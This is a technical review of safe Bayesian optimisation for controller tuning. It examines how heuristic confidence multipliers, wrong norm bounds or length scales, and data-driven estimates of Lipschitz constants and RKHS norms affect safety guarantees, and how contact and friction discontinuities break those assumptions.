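Using a fixed constant as the multiplier removes the first step of the safety proof, the claim that all intervals are valid with probability at least 1 − δ. The remaining steps are still correct, but they depend on that unproven claim. A fixed constant may not correspond to any δ. In the cruise-control example, the reading shows a margin of at least 0.9, so the norm must also be at least 0.9. The formula then gives a multiplier of at least 3.05 even for δ = 1, which guarantees nothing, so multipliers of 2 and 3 correspond to no failure probability.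 A multiplier of 4 corresponds to a δ of about 8 per cent if the norm is exactly 0.9 and the engineer takes no more readings.

Setting β = 2 may still be safe. The formula is a sufficient condition for validity, so a narrower interval may also contain the true function. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### One hundred functions of norm 10

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals alone. They generated 100 functions of one input between 0 and 1, each with a norm of exactly 10 under a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 readings at random inputs, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and noise level and checked whether the function stayed inside μ ± 2σ everywhere.

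On average, a function left the interval in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation across functions of 3,882. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 4,450, so the functions must have fallen largely into two groups, one for which the interval nearly always failed and one for which it hardly ever did. For an engineer with one car, this is worse than an even 27 per cent failure rate, because repeating the experiment on an unlucky car would mostly repeat the failure.

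They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of norm 10, starting from safe settings. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, so part of the range was unsafe. They gave every version a valid Lipschitz constant, 10 per cent above the steepest slope they measured on a fine grid. One version used β = 2. Three others, which they call Real-β-SafeOpt, computed β with δ = 0.01 from a stated norm bound that was too small in one version, correct in another and too large in the third. The last row is for LoSBO, which certifies settings using only a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit.

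| Version | Runs not started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (true norm) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| B = 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

Final performance compares the algorithm's recommended setting with the best one. A score of 100 per cent means that the algorithm found the maximum, and 0 means that its choice only just meets the safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues do not define "not started", but they describe an algorithm that gets stuck because its bounds allow no further exploration.

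A norm-bound guarantee applies to each function separately, so the row for B = 2.5 should be judged by the worst function rather than the average. The designer asked for a failure probability of at most 1 per cent. The average rate was 0.859 per cent, but on the worst function Fiedler and colleagues counted 1,338 violations in 10,000 runs, more than 13 times the permitted rate. Chance cannot explain this result, since a true rate of 1 per cent would produce about 100 violations, give or take 10 or 20. They chose that function because it produced many violations, which is fair because a single counterexample refutes a claim about every function.

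With the correct norm there were no violations in a million runs, although the guarantee would have allowed about 10,000. The bound is therefore far from tight, and this slack kept nearly a third of the runs from starting, even though the algorithm had the exact norm, which no engineer would have.

LoSBO had no safety violations, but its proof already rules them out when the Lipschitz constant and noise limit are valid, so the experiment could only have exposed a programming error. The more useful result is that LoSBO performed at least as well as the other versions while remaining safe. Fiedler and colleagues obtained the Lipschitz constant by examining the true function, and they did not test LoSBO with a constant that was too small. The table therefore compares a kernel method given a wrong norm bound with a Lipschitz method given a correct constant, and it cannot show which assumption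 does less harm when it is wrong.

The violation rates also depend on how Fiedler and colleagues built the test functions. They combined functions from a standard basis of the kernel's space, and they note that the results look bumpier than weighted sums of kernel functions and seem harder for the error bounds to cover. They also chose the norm of 10. If the margins of real cars mostly have norms near 1, β = 2 would probably fail less often than in the table, but the engineer would need to know the norm to rely on this.

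### Unsafe or unusable

An engineer who doesn't know the norm bound B has to guess, and guessing too low or too high causes problems. Setting B to a quarter of the true norm led to unsafe trials, and setting it to twice the true norm stopped two runs in three from starting. A safety factor of 2 was therefore too large here, although it is modest by engineering standards and engineers usually respond to uncertainty with a generous one.

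A guess at the norm bound that is too large is easy to notice because the algorithm does not explore, whereas with one that is too small the algorithm appears to work well until a failure occurs. In the table, both unsafe versions of SafeOpt achieved a final performance of nearly 89 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the version with the correct norm. An engineer who adjusted B or β until the algorithm explored well would therefore tend to move towards the unsafe values. Fiedler and colleagues object to such adjustment on principle, because SafeOpt is meant for problems where the first trial already has to be safe, which leaves no earlier phase for trying out multipliers. They add that a designer who finds β by trial and error has in effect built a different algorithm, to which the theorem does not apply.

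Engineering knowledge doesn't resolve the dilemma, because it tends to give a lower bound on the norm when an upper bound is needed. With a length scale of 0.2, an engineer who has seen the margin change at a rate of 10 per unit of gain can conclude that the norm is at least 2, but knowing that the rate never exceeds 10 gives no upper bound. Fiedler and colleagues observe that numerical methods based on many of the formulas for the norm also generally yield lower bounds, and that these formulas require exact function values, while the engineer has only noisy readings.

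The March 2024 preprint of the same study also suggests why the problem attracted little attention in machine learning. To prove how fast a support vector machine or a similar method learns, a theorist only has to assume that the target function belongs to the right space, or that functions in the space approximate it well. The norm appears in the analysis, but the program doesn't need its value, whereas SafeOpt needs a bound on the norm as an input. Some researchers now try to estimate this bound from data, which raises the question of what justifies the estimate.

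### A wrong length scale

A correct B does not protect against a wrong length scale. Suppose the true length scale of the margin is 0.05 and the engineer assumes 0.2. After one reading at 0.30, the standard deviation at 0.35 should be 0.80, but the formula gives 0.26 with the assumed length scale. For the same β, the interval is about a third as wide as it should be.

The norm changes too, since it depends on the kernel. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2 and one input, multiplying the length scale by 4 multiplies a function's norm by a factor between 1/2 and 8, which approaches 1/2 for very long waves and 8 for very short ones. If the assumed length scale is 4 times the true one, a function with a norm of 10 under the true kernel can have a norm of nearly 80 under the assumed one, and B = 10 is then too small. With the squared-exponential kernel, the same error can make the norm infinite,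 and then no B is valid.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this case with functions from a Matérn kernel, giving Real-β-SafeOpt a length scale four times too large. Unsafe trials occurred, but the published rates contradict each other. They report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43 per cent, for the worst function. The overall rate cannot exceed the rate for the worst function, so at least one of the figures is wrong. Both appear in the March 2024 preprint and in the version that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published that September. The experiment is therefore evidence that such an error can cause violations in practice, but it does not establish how often.

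With a length scale five times too small, both SafeOpt and LoSBO performed worse, but Fiedler and colleagues report no violations. This fits the formula, because a short length scale keeps σ large away from the data. The result suggests that a designer who is unsure of the length scale should choose a short one and accept slower exploration.

Fiedler and colleagues also generated functions from a Matérn kernel and fitted them using a squared-exponential kernel with the same length scale. Performance hardly changed, and they suspect that the length scale matters more than the kernel family. In theory, this mismatch is the more serious one, because functions built from Matérn bumps are not analytic, so no finite B bounds their norm under the squared-exponential kernel. The algorithm still explored well, but this is not evidence that its intervals were valid, and the researchers give no violation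 rate for this case.

### From synthetic functions to hardware

All these failure rates come from synthetic functions of one input. SafeOpt's grid becomes impractical beyond about three inputs, and Fiedler and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of norm bounds in higher dimensions. They tested a grid-free variant of LoSBO on functions with 2, 6 and 10 inputs, but compared it only with random search. In most of their one-input experiments, they also placed the starting point in the same connected safe region as the maximum. A real controller's best gains may lie beyond an unsafe range that no safe method could cross in small steps.

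Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that heuristic multipliers have worked well on real machines. They argue that this is consistent with their own results because SafeOpt, as used in practice, behaves cautiously but does not enforce a hard constraint. Cautious behavior may be enough when a crash would only break a propeller.

The good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If β = 2 failed on hardware at the average rate in the table, a laboratory would need about 75 complete tuning runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a violation, so a demonstration with a handful of runs would usually show none. Ten runs would almost certainly include a violation on a system like the worst function, but a laboratory doesn't know in advance which kind of system it has.

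Later work has kept the approach without settling the violation rates. Fiedler and colleagues restated their findings for control engineers in 2025, using the same experiments, and said they were working on tuning an automotive tracking controller. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) still describes modeling an unknown constraint with a Gaussian process and trying only settings that are safe with high probability as common practice. Stenger and colleagues reviewed the hardware studies, found that the field lacks standard benchmark problems for control, and began to assemble a set. Without shared benchmarks, violation rates from different laboratories are hard to compare, and a multiplier's success on one machine is little evidence that it will work on another.

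## Whether the constants can be estimated from data

Finite data give only lower bounds on L and B, but a safety proof needs upper bounds, so an engineer who cannot derive these constants from the physics cannot get the needed bounds from measurements alone. The slope between any two readings is a lower bound on L, and the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant, which is easy to compute, is a lower bound on B.

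### Refuting a constant and confirming it

Take readings y₁ and y₂ at inputs x₁ and x₂. If each reading is wrong by at most E, the true values differ by at least |y₁ − y₂| − 2E. The inputs may be uncertain too, for example when a sensor measures the car's speed. If each input is wrong by at most e, the true inputs are at most d(x₁, x₂) + 2e apart. Therefore

L ≥ (|y₁ − y₂| − 2E) / (d(x₁, x₂) + 2e)

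Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, estimate L as the largest such quotient over all pairs. In the earlier example, a quotient of 6 between two readings at gains 0.1 apart ruled out L = 5. If each of those gains could be off by 0.01, the quotient would drop to 5, which is consistent with L = 5. E has to cover everything that disturbs the output. Jin and colleagues subtract only sensor error, although their model also includes process noise, so their estimate can exceed the true constant and rule out a valid one.

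If the readings are exact, the lower bound on B is the norm of the interpolant. If they are noisy, it is the smallest norm of any function that passes within E of every reading. In the kernel example, the exact margins of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 required a norm of at least 1.18. If each reading could be off by 0.1, the bound falls to 0.90, because a single bump of height 0.9 centred at 0.30 passes within 0.1 of all three.

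The data give no upper bound on the Lipschitz constant or the RKHS norm. The function can dip arbitrarily steeply between the tested gains, and adding a large enough multiple of a nonzero RKHS function that is zero at those gains makes the norm arbitrarily large without changing the values there. The data can therefore show that an assumed constant is too small, but never that it is large enough.

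Even a refutation can take a lot of data. Jin and colleagues recorded simulated vehicles steering towards the centre of their group, then tested whether trajectories of vehicles steering away from it were compatible with the same dynamics. With the smallest data sets, the Lipschitz bounds were so loose that none of 20 new trajectories contradicted them. More did as the data grew from 16 points to 208.

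Jin and colleagues also claim that, with enough data, their estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. But the theorem they cite limits only the share of pairs whose slope exceeds the estimate. With 461 random samples, this share is below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. If the margin is flat except for one dip of depth 1.2 and total width 0.01, the sides of the dip have a slope of 240, but only about 0.5 per cent of pairs have a slope above 5. An estimate of 5 would then satisfy the theorem and still be too small by a factor of 48.

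### Estimators of the Lipschitz constant

The largest observed slope is a lower bound, and the simplest way to get above it is to multiply it by a factor greater than 1, as Roman Strongin's rule from global optimisation does. Choosing a factor of 2 assumes that the largest observed slope is at least half the true maximum. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, call such overestimates provably unreliable, even for functions that are Lipschitz everywhere. If all the engineer's readings are 1.0, the largest observed slope is 0, and multiplying it by any factor still gives 0.

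Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz Constant of a Function*, instead used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in random samples. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, adapted the idea to robots. They estimate L for the difference between the true dynamics and a learned model, in four steps:

- Draw many random pairs of inputs, calculate the slope for each pair and keep the largest.
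- Repeat this with new pairs to collect a sample of largest slopes.
- Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a highest possible value, and check the fit with a statistical test.
- Take the fitted highest value and add an allowance for the uncertainty of the fit.

The allowance is meant to make the estimate exceed the true constant with a chosen probability ρ. The samples must be independent. The dynamics must also be deterministic, because noisy readings at the same input can differ, which would imply an infinite slope. Knuth and colleagues state that the probability ρ holds only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. They need three such constants and put the overall probability of safety at at least ρ³, which is about 97 per cent for ρ = 0.99.

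The goodness-of-fit test gives limited protection against underestimating the constant. If every random pair misses a narrow dip in the function, all the largest slopes come from the smooth part. These slopes may fit the distribution perfectly, but the fitted maximum is then only the steepest slope of the smooth part.

Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate L from archived data. They calculate the slope between every pair of readings and smooth the histogram of these slopes with kernel density estimation, which replaces each slope with a small bump and adds up the bumps. Their estimate is the largest slope at which the smoothed density exceeds a small threshold. It is usually higher than the largest observed slope because the bumps spread past that slope.

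The paper reports tests on five functions of one input, with 100 runs for each setting, in which every estimate exceeded the true constant. One function was a known counterexample to Strongin's rule, with a true constant of 8.38. With the higher of the two thresholds, the average estimate for this function was 8.97 from 100 samples and 8.51 from 500. This is a good record, but none of the five functions had features too narrow for 100 samples to find.

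Their theorem is weaker than these results suggest. It guarantees that with enough uniformly random samples, some pair probably has a slope close to the steepest one, but not that the final estimate exceeds L. It also assumes that the function is twice differentiable and that its steepest slope lies within the sampled region. The number of samples needed depends on an unspecified constant. Halving the tolerance in their bound multiplies the required sample size by 2 for one input, 32 for three and 2,048 for six.

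Calliess's adaptive version of kinky inference starts with a small constant and raises it only when new data contradict it, rather than trying to exceed the lower bound. Jin and colleagues describe their quotient as an extension of this method to noisy inputs. The predictions can become accurate as data fill the region, which may be enough if early mistakes do little harm. But the error bound isn't reliable until the data contain a slope close to the steepest one, and the controller has no way to detect when this has happened.

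### How many samples an estimate takes

In a second paper from 2023, *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, Huang, Roberts and Calliess studied how many samples it takes to estimate L. They derived lower bounds that apply to any method, with and without noise. They also proposed a method based on least-squares regression and proved that the number of samples it needs grows at the best possible rate for exact readings and for Gaussian noise.

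A rough calculation shows why noise makes the problem so much harder. Suppose the slope changes by at most M per unit of input, and the engineer wants to know the steepest slope to within ε. With exact readings, a grid with spacing of about ε/M is fine enough, which takes about (M/ε)^d readings for d inputs. With noise, the engineer has to fit a slope to many readings within each small neighbourhood. The noise in a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the neighbourhood's size and to the square root of the number of readings in it, so each neighbourhood needs a number of readings proportional to 1/ε⁴. Halving ε then has the following effect:

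| Number of inputs | Exact readings | Noisy readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 128 times as many |
| 6 | 64 times as many | 1,024 times as many |

If M, the bound on the second derivative, is known, the data give an upper bound on L. Suppose M = 50 and the engineer has exact readings every 0.01. The slope between two neighbouring readings equals the function's slope somewhere between them, so the function's slope elsewhere in that interval differs from it by at most 0.5. The largest observed slope plus 0.5 is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant. However, the engineer has to know M, and finite data give only a lower bound on M as well. A guaranteed upper bound on M would require a bound on the third derivative.

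### Random functions through the data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, proposed a way to estimate the norm bound B while tuning a controller. Their algorithm generates thousands of random functions that fit the readings up to noise. Each function is a weighted sum of kernel bumps. Some bumps are centred on the tested settings, and the readings determine their weights. The others have random centres and random weights between −a and a, where the designer chooses a.

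The algorithm calculates the norm of each random function and requires B to be at least the average of these norms plus an allowance for sampling error. In an example with a true norm of 1, this threshold was 5.71 after five readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm over infinitely many such random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate this assumption, especially with a large true norm, few readings and a small a.

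They also tested the algorithm with a deliberately small limit, a = 0.04, on a function of norm 2. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tried unsafe settings, while PACSBO remained safe. But they point out that with a limit this small, the estimate may come entirely from a neural network they had trained to predict norms, in which case the statistical bound adds nothing.

A year later, Tokmak and colleagues replaced the average with a high percentile and proved that the resulting algorithm is safe under its assumptions. It generates m random functions, sorts them by norm, discards the r largest norms and uses the next one as B. The designer chooses γ, the acceptable probability that B is too small, and κ, the acceptable probability that an unlucky set of random functions spoils this guarantee. The algorithm may discard r functions if

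Σᵢ₌₀ʳ (m choose i) γⁱ(1 − γ)^(m−i) ≤ κ

The left side is the probability that at most r of m independent draws land in the top fraction γ of their distribution. With the published settings of m = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the algorithm discards about 78 functions. If the true norm is an independent draw from the same distribution as the random norms, this kind of result, called a scenario bound, gives 99 per cent confidence that B is large enough with a probability of at least 90 per cent. Allowing another 1 per cent for unlucky noise lowers the guaranteed probability of safety to only about 89 per cent.

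The assumption about the true norm is hard to defend for a single car. Tokmak and colleagues concede that the unknown function is fixed and that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it. They also concede that their random functions amount to a prior, which essentially puts them in the Bayesian setting. They reply that assuming a known B also restricts the function in advance. That is true, but they present their method as a way to learn the bound from data, so it matters how much of the estimate comes from the data.

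For exact readings, one can separate the two contributions. Let s be the interpolant of the readings, g the part of a random function with random weights, and s_g the interpolant of g at the tested settings. The complete random function is s + (g − s_g). Since g − s_g is zero at every tested setting, the squared norms add up:

‖random function‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖g − s_g‖²

The first term is the lower bound already given by the readings. The second depends on how the designer generates the random functions and on which settings the algorithm has tested, but not on the measured values. A steep slope in the data therefore raises the estimate only through the lower bound.

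This makes the designer's choice of generator crucial. Tokmak and colleagues use 500 bumps on the full range, with a = 1, and note that this allows norms of up to 500. But a norm of 500 would require all the weights to be at their limit with the same sign, and all the bumps to have the same centre. With independent random weights, the average squared norm before any data is 500/3, so a typical norm is about 13. Halving a halves the typical norm. Choosing a and the number of bumps therefore largely replaces choosing B in SafeOpt.

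Tokmak and colleagues checked the estimator on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10. It underestimated the norm for two of them, well within the permitted 10 per cent. However, these test functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, and all had smaller norms than the generator typically produces. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the estimator would perform on a flat margin with one narrow dip.

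On a function of norm 5, SafeOpt did not find the best setting in the available trials with B = 25, and it tried unsafe settings with B = 1. The complete algorithm found the best setting without a violation. It also remained safe on six simulated robot and vehicle tasks with between one and eight settings to tune, including a lunar lander that crashed when SafeOpt tuned it with too small a norm. Some of this improvement comes from another feature of the algorithm, which divides the range into small cubes and searches each one on its own grid. SafeOpt barely explored in the tasks with six and eight settings, even with a small norm, because its single grid was too coarse.

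Both versions also tuned two controller gains on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven rotating arm has to balance upright. The 2024 run had 15 trials and the 2025 run had 30, with no reported failures. This shows that the method can run on hardware, but it is weak evidence about the norm estimate, since a method with a 10 per cent chance of failure per run would complete two runs without failure about 81 per cent of the time.

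### Extrapolating the norm from finer grids

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without random functions. They take readings on a sequence of ever finer grids and track the norm of the interpolant, which rises towards the true norm. Let h be the largest distance from any input to the nearest reading. If the function is somewhat smoother than membership in the RKHS requires, the norm of f − s shrinks at least as fast as some power of h. Since ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖², this suggests fitting the curve

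‖s‖² ≈ c − c′h^β

to the observed norms and using √c as the estimate of ‖f‖. A second algorithm measures how quickly the interpolant changes from one grid to the next and adds up the changes still to come as a geometric series. It is designed to give an upper bound. The designer does not have to know how much extra smoothness the function has.

A margin of exactly 1.0 at every gain from 0 to 1 shows how the extrapolation works. With the Matérn kernel for α = 1/2 and ℓ = 0.2, the interpolants have these norms:

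| Spacing of the gains | Number of readings | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 3.311 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 3.449 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 3.487 |

The first refinement adds 0.139 to the squared norm and the second adds 0.038, which is smaller by a factor of 3.7. If the additions keep shrinking by this factor, the remaining ones will add 0.014 in total, and the squared norm will approach 3.501. The true squared norm is 3.5, so the estimated norm of 1.87 is nearly exact.

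If the margin also has a dip of depth 1.2 and half-width 0.02, centred at 0.375, its true norm is 4.2, but the estimate is still 1.87 because none of the 21 tested gains falls within the dip. This margin satisfies the extra smoothness condition, which for this kernel allows even functions with corners. The convergence theorem therefore applies, but the estimate only starts to behave as expected once the grid is fine enough to detect the dip. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms are "to some extent heuristic" with finitely many readings, and compare them to using the central limit theorem on a finite sample.

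The extrapolation is very accurate on smooth test functions. Wenzel and colleagues used up to 513 readings for functions of one input and up to 6,561 for functions of two. They could calculate the true norm in 16 cases, all with one input, and the table gives four of these.

| Function on −1 to 1 | Matérn α | Estimate | Estimated upper bound | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | 1/2 | 1.52753 | 1.52757 | 1.52752 |
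| sin(2πx) | 1/2 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| sin(2πx) | 3/2 | 21.190 | 21.288 | 21.192 |
| sin(2πx) | 5/2 | 64.734 | 65.031 | 64.689 |

The estimated upper bound was never more than about 0.5 per cent too high. Wenzel and colleagues write that it always exceeded the true norm, but in the second row it is 0.00007 too low. An error of this size would hardly matter in practice, and a tiny safety factor would remove it, but it confirms that the algorithm estimates an upper bound instead of proving one.

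The method also requires exact readings, permission to test every input, and a dense grid. At 81 points per dimension, a three-dimensional input would take 531,441 readings. The method covers Matérn and similar kernels of finite smoothness, but not the squared-exponential kernel.

Wenzel and colleagues' control example meets these conditions because it involves no physical experiments. A predictive controller for a chemical reactor has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which can be too slow for real-time use. They want to replace the controller with an interpolant that is faster to evaluate, so the unknown function is the rule that maps the reactor's state to the controller's output. A computer can evaluate this rule exactly at any state. They estimated the rule's norm as 45.96 and built an interpolant from 50 random states. The resulting error bound held at all 10,000 grid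 states they checked. The true norm is unknown here, and a smaller estimate might have passed the same check.

### Error bounds that adapt to the data

Statisticians have proved that adaptive confidence bands do not exist in general, so a designer cannot count on using one instead of estimating the constant. A *confidence band* is an error bound that covers the whole function at once. An adaptive band would be narrow if the function is smooth, wide if it is rough, and valid in both cases.

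The dip example again shows why, this time with noisy data. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 readings spread evenly over the gains from 0 to 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the true margin is flat. A dip of depth 0.09 whose sides have a slope of 50 would affect only three or four readings. Even in the best test for this particular dip, it would shift the test statistic by only about one standard deviation, so the test could not reliably distinguish the dipped margin from the flat one.

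A band that contains the true function with 95 per cent probability, for every function with L = 50, must therefore contain both margins in at least about half of all data sets. In those cases it is at least 0.09 wide at the centre of the dip, even though the true margin is flat. If the engineer knew that L = 5, the same calculation would give a minimum width of only about 0.04, but smooth-looking readings do not justify using the narrower band.

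Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, proved a general version of this result for the value of a function at one point. Not knowing L widens the interval by a constant factor. Not knowing how many derivatives the function has is worse, because the gap between the width needed for rough functions and the width possible for smooth ones grows as readings accumulate. Some methods can still predict about as accurately as if the smoothness were known in advance, but they cannot provide a valid and equally tight bound on their error.

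Adaptive bands are possible if the designer excludes the troublesome functions. *Confidence bands in density estimation* (Giné and Nickl, 2010) does this with a *self-similarity* condition, which requires a function to be about as irregular at fine scales as its behaviour at coarse scales suggests. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (Bull, 2012) shows that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable and argues that self-similar functions are typical. This is more reassuring for a statistician who wants a method to work on most functions than for someone tuning a car, because self-similarity excludes a flat margin with one narrow dip. The extrapolation of Wenzel and colleagues makes a similar assumption, that the trend on coarse grids continues on finer ones.

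Algorithms that choose their own trials face a related limit. *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* (Locatelli and Carpentier, 2018) studies learners that try to collect as much reward as possible while they search for the best setting. It proves that no strategy can do as well at every level of smoothness as one that knows the level in advance, although extra information about the function can make this possible. The result concerns lost reward, not safety, but it shows that choosing trials well does not fully make up for not knowing the smoothness.

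### Trials that must already be safe

All of these estimators need data from the region where the designer will use the constant, but in safe control the designer needs the constant first, to decide which trials in that region are allowed. Suppose the designer has exact margins of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96 at gains of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The largest observed slope is 0.4, and doubling it for safety gives L = 0.8. The last reading then certifies every gain within 1.2 of 0.30, which is the whole range, although the readings cover only a tenth of it. If the margin falls steeply beyond 0.50, the designer may not discover that L = 0.8 is too small until a trial crashes.

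Tokmak and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating a separate norm for each small cube around the tested settings. They argue that the norm in unsafe regions is irrelevant because the algorithm never goes there, and they expect the function to be least smooth there. But every new trial lies at an untested setting, and near the safety boundary a cube around a safe setting also contains unsafe ones. The assumption about random norms must therefore hold in each cube, including the part without data.

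If trials have already been run, their archived data can be used to estimate the Lipschitz constant L without new ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate L from historical data before their controller takes any action, then design an initial controller that stabilizes the system for every unknown component with that constant. The controller remains valid if the estimate is too large. However, the archive has to cover the steepest part of the function. In their example, 1.5 sin(q), the slope reaches 1.5 at q = 0, but an archive that only covers q from 1 to 2 contains no slope above 0.81. Archives from normal operation are likely to have such gaps, because operators avoid conditions where the system behaves badly.

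A simulator allows unsafe trials at no risk and provides as many exact readings as computing time allows, but the resulting constant describes the simulator, not the real car. If the simulated margin has a Lipschitz constant of 4, and the difference between the real and simulated margins has a constant of 2, then 6 is a valid constant for the real car's margin. The engineer can get the 4 from the simulator but needs trials on the real car, or another assumption, to get the 2.

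## Systems with jumps, impacts and stability boundaries

Estimating a constant makes sense only if a usable one exists, and some ordinary systems don't have one. Take a 1 kg body landing on a floor with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m. If z is the body's height in metres above the uncompressed floor, its acceleration in m/s² is

−9.81 + 100,000 · max(0, −z)

As a function of height, this acceleration has a Lipschitz constant of 100,000 per second squared. An exact measurement of the acceleration at one height therefore determines it to within 1 m/s² only at heights within 0.01 mm of that point. A body that lands at 1 m/s compresses the floor by about 3.3 mm, so covering that range requires about 160 such measurements, even with height as the only input. A 1 mm error in the measured height can also change the predicted acceleration by 100 m/s².

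### Impacts

Contact is shorter on a stiffer floor, and on a perfectly rigid floor the velocity jumps. Suppose the body is falling at 1 m/s, bounces without losing speed, and the controller needs to know its velocity 5 milliseconds from now. Ignoring gravity, that velocity is −1 m/s if the body is now more than 5 mm above the floor and +1 m/s if it is less. Because this function jumps at 5 mm, it has no Lipschitz or Hölder constant and no finite norm under the usual kernels.

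The body's height after 5 milliseconds is |z − 0.005|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A designer may therefore avoid the problem if the constraint involves only the height. This doesn't work for a cube that lands on a corner, because two almost identical throws can tip it in opposite directions, making its position differ too.

Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, measured how stiffness affects learning. They simulated throws of a 10 cm cube onto floors of three stiffnesses and trained neural networks to predict the motion, tuning the training separately for each floor. Stiffness divided by mass ranged from 100 per second squared for the softest floor to 2,500 for the hardest. Even the hardest floor had only a fortieth of the value in the example above, and the cube sank 12 mm into it. Networks trained on 5,000 throws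 onto the hardest floor made worse long-term predictions than networks trained on 50 throws onto the softest.

Part of this gap comes from noise. Even the exact simulator, when started from a noisy measurement, had a squared velocity error 26 times larger on the hardest floor than on the softest. But the networks' own errors also grew, which Parmar and colleagues attribute partly to deep learning's tendency to choose smooth functions. The study covers one simulated object and offers no safety guarantee, but it suggests that success in a simulator with soft contacts is poor evidence of success on a rigid robot.

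Adding a known physical model doesn't necessarily make the unknown component smoother. Suppose the designer's model includes the stiff floor but places it 1 mm too high. The unknown component is the difference between the true and modelled accelerations. It is zero above the modelled floor, changes by 100 m/s² over the next millimetre down and stays constant below that, so its Lipschitz constant is still 100,000. With a rigid floor, the learned correction has to cancel the jump at the modelled height and add one at the true height.

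A designer can instead learn the height of the floor. *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions* (Bianchini, Halm and colleagues, 2021) analyses this for a falling point mass simulated in time steps of length Δt. The predicted velocity changes with the assumed floor height at a rate of up to 1/Δt, which is 200 m/s per metre for a 5 ms step. A 1 mm error in the floor height can therefore change the predicted velocity by 0.2 m/s, or by 2 m/s if the step is ten times shorter. The usual training loss penalises this velocity error, even though the floor height is only 1 mm off.

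Bianchini and colleagues prefer to measure *graph distance*, the distance from a data point to the nearest input–output pair that the model allows. A prediction that is correct for a state 1 mm away then counts as nearly correct. They train with a loss that allows small violations of the contact laws but penalizes them, and show that this loss limits the graph distance. In their example, training with it requires less than a hundredth of the data for the same bound on the gap between training error and expected error. However, the bound applies to average error on data from the same distribution, while a safety guarantee requires a limit on the error at every state the controller might visit.

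Another option is to smooth the contact. *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (2026) applies barrier functions to a smoothed model and assumes that its dynamics are locally Lipschitz. Smoothing makes this assumption reasonable, but a proof about the smoothed model applies to the real robot only if the designer bounds the difference between the two. Reducing the floor stiffness from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the falling body's Lipschitz constant by a factor of 100, but the body sinks about 43 mm instead of 3.3 mm.

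### Friction and switching controllers

Dry friction causes a jump in acceleration instead of velocity. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) describes a brick sliding on a ramp. In the Coulomb model, friction has a constant size and always opposes the motion, so it reverses when the velocity v changes sign. On a 20-degree ramp with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the acceleration is −1.25 m/s² when the brick slides down and 7.96 m/s² when it slides up. Any continuous model of this function is wrong by at least 4.6 m/s² somewhere near v = 0, however much data it uses.

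The jump also affects what counts as a trajectory. A brick that starts downhill at 1 m/s stops after 0.8 seconds and stays at rest. But if friction is set to zero at v = 0, the equation gives a resting brick an acceleration of 3.36 m/s², so staying at rest is not a solution.

*Filippov solutions* fix this by replacing the single value at a jump with a set of values. With one variable, the set contains every value between the limits from the two sides. In higher dimensions, it contains all weighted averages of the limits from nearby states. A trajectory is a Filippov solution if its rate of change belongs to the set at almost every moment. For the brick at rest, the set runs from −1.25 to 7.96, which includes zero, so the brick may stay still.

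Filippov solutions need not be unique. If x′ is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, a state at 0 can move either way. A safety proof therefore has to cover every solution. One sufficient condition is that, at each boundary state, a smooth barrier function h strictly increases for every value of x′ in the Filippov set. To check this, the designer needs a bound on the whole set, including the limits from both sides of the jump.

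*Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) makes the more common assumption that the unknown dynamics are Lipschitz, which guarantees unique trajectories. According to the paper, a broad class of smooth systems satisfies this assumption, but the brick does not.

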